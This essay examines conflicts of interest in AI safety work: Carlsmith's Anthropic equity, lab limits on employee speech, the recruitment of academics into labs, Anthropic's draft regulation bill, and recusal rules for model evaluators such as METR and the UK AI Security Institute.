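Critics pressed Carlsmith hardest on money. One asked why someone who helps to judge whether Claude's character is safe should own shares that would lose value if it were not. If an employee has $2 million in shares and recommends a delay that cuts the share price by a fifth, the employee loses $400,000. Carlsmith replied that he would accept the shares for now and might give them up later. He cited the good he could do by donating the money, but also his own freedom and security and his family's needs. An Anthropic employee in the same discussion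 said that friends, status and a stable job probably biased him far more than his shares did. The critic's side had the fair answer that people don't notice everything that sways them.

Paying safety staff entirely in cash, at the same total value, would remove this conflict without making the jobs less attractive than capabilities work. It would not reduce the social pressure. It also wouldn't help much if only safety staff gave up shares, because executives make the final decisions and own far more of the company. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that Jacob Coxon pledged to donate his equity after resigning from Anthropic. Coxon made the pledge after speaking out, so it protects his credibility more than it could have affected his judgement at work.

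Carlsmith negotiated unusual freedom to speak. Anthropic has to approve what he writes about his work there, but he can publish his views on AI in general if he makes clear that they are his own. Others seem to have less freedom. Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* explains that a set of interviews about catastrophic risk featured mostly former lab employees because labs discourage current ones from discussing it, mainly through cultural pressure and especially at Anthropic. He also mentions Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and he thought progress was already too fast. People who resign are easier to interview for many reasons, so the shortage of current employees doesn't prove that anyone silenced them, but it is consistent with the history of non-disparagement agreements at all three leading labs.

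Celia Ford describes how AI labs are drawing staff from other institutions in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026), an issue of the newsletter Transformer. In the first half of 2026, the economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas left academic posts for Anthropic or DeepMind. So did the philosophers Henry Shevlin and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a co-author of the study of hostility and disengagement between AI safety and AI ethics. American professors in such fields typically earn between $80,000 and $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic makes nearly three times as much. Borrowing Carlsmith's phrase "epistemically permeable", Ford argues that people who absorb the views around them will drift towards those of the leaders they are supposed to criticise.

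She acknowledges that academics have bad incentives too and that lab staff criticise their employers surprisingly openly. Her list is also mostly of economists and philosophers, not technical safety researchers. The depletion argument is weak for junior technical staff, since many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants and a non-profit that loses a recent graduate can find another. It is much stronger for senior people, who supervise everyone else, so a small non-profit that loses one may also have to stop taking on newcomers.

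### Where the disagreement lies

One reader wrote that Carlsmith's essay was a complete justification for not working at Anthropic, and that Carlsmith had ignored the option of opposing the company, for instance by campaigning for an international treaty on superintelligence. Carlsmith didn't entirely ignore that option. He supports restraint, but thinks the extra time is of little use unless someone learns how to make AI safe, and that labs can help bring restraint about by sharing evidence of danger and backing regulation. The reader's criticism is stronger on what Carlsmith gave up. He discusses A and C in the formula at length but says he will not explain his reasoning about D, so nobody else can tell whether he made the right choice.

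There is mixed evidence on whether Anthropic will back regulation. In late 2026, Wiblin described a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating. Under the draft, the commerce secretary could halt a training run only by persuading a court that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work, and the order would expire after 45 days. States would lose the power to stop a model over catastrophic risk. Wiblin is an avowed critic working from a leaked text, and the president would keep other powers such as export controls. Even so, the draft counts against Carlsmith's expectation that Anthropic would support the right kind of restraint. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay training its next flagship model supports that expectation, though a company gives up far less by choosing to pause than by letting a government stop it.

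Neither side has much evidence about what individual researchers change after joining a lab. The argument for joining is strongest for people whose experiments need frontier models, or who would fill a post that nobody else could fill nearly as well. It is much weaker for economists, lawyers and policy experts, who need little computing power and whose independence is a large part of their value.

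### From labs to evaluators and governments

Some expertise also flows out of the labs. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute have both hired researchers from frontier labs, and Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Mowshowitz's *AI #166* reports that in April 2026 Collin Burns, another former OpenAI alignment researcher, came close to leading that centre.

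These organisations are small. McAleese lists 50 technical and 25 governance staff at the British institute, 31 people at METR and 10 at the American centre. Together they have less than a third as many people as Glass.ai counts as safety staff at the four labs whose models they may have to test. They could hardly test those models without recruits who know how labs train and run them, since even Anthropic had some trouble testing OpenAI's.

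An evaluator who used to work at a lab may have to judge the work of former colleagues, and some evaluators later join a lab, as Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni did. An evaluator who finds a serious flaw may therefore embarrass a friend or a future employer, though none of this shows that anyone went easy on a lab.

In June 2026, the White House told OpenAI to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6 and approved early customers one at a time. Hashim reports that two White House offices made the decision, partly to give the government time to finish its system for testing models. If test results can delay a product worth billions of dollars, a lab has much more reason to care who does the testing.

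Recusal rules generally require American federal employees to stay out of any specific matter involving a company that employed them within the past year, unless their agency authorises them to take part. A criminal statute also bars them from working on matters that would affect their own investments or a company with which they are negotiating for a job. British civil servants have to declare relevant interests, and the government can delay or restrict the jobs they take after leaving. These public-service rules don't bind METR, a private non-profit, so it has to set its own.

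Rules like these deal best with shares and recent employment. A tester can sell shares and wait a year, but friendships and shared houses last longer. The rules also don't cover someone who hopes a lab will hire them one day, though Ford thinks that hope is enough to change a person's incentives.

Because the field is so small, stricter recusal could leave evaluators short of qualified staff. An evaluator with 30 staff might have eight who once worked at a certain lab and another four with a partner or close friend there. Excluding all 12 would remove 40% of the staff, probably including those who understand the lab's systems best. A less restrictive rule would let former employees help set up the tests but leave the scoring and the final report to people without such ties. Funders and board members would need similar limits, because they can influence an evaluator without seeing a test.

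In November 2026, OpenAI introduced outside evaluators whom Mowshowitz describes as "somewhat embedded" in the company. They gain inside knowledge without changing employers. They may also form the same kinds of friendships as staff do, and a recusal rule based on past employment would not apply to them.
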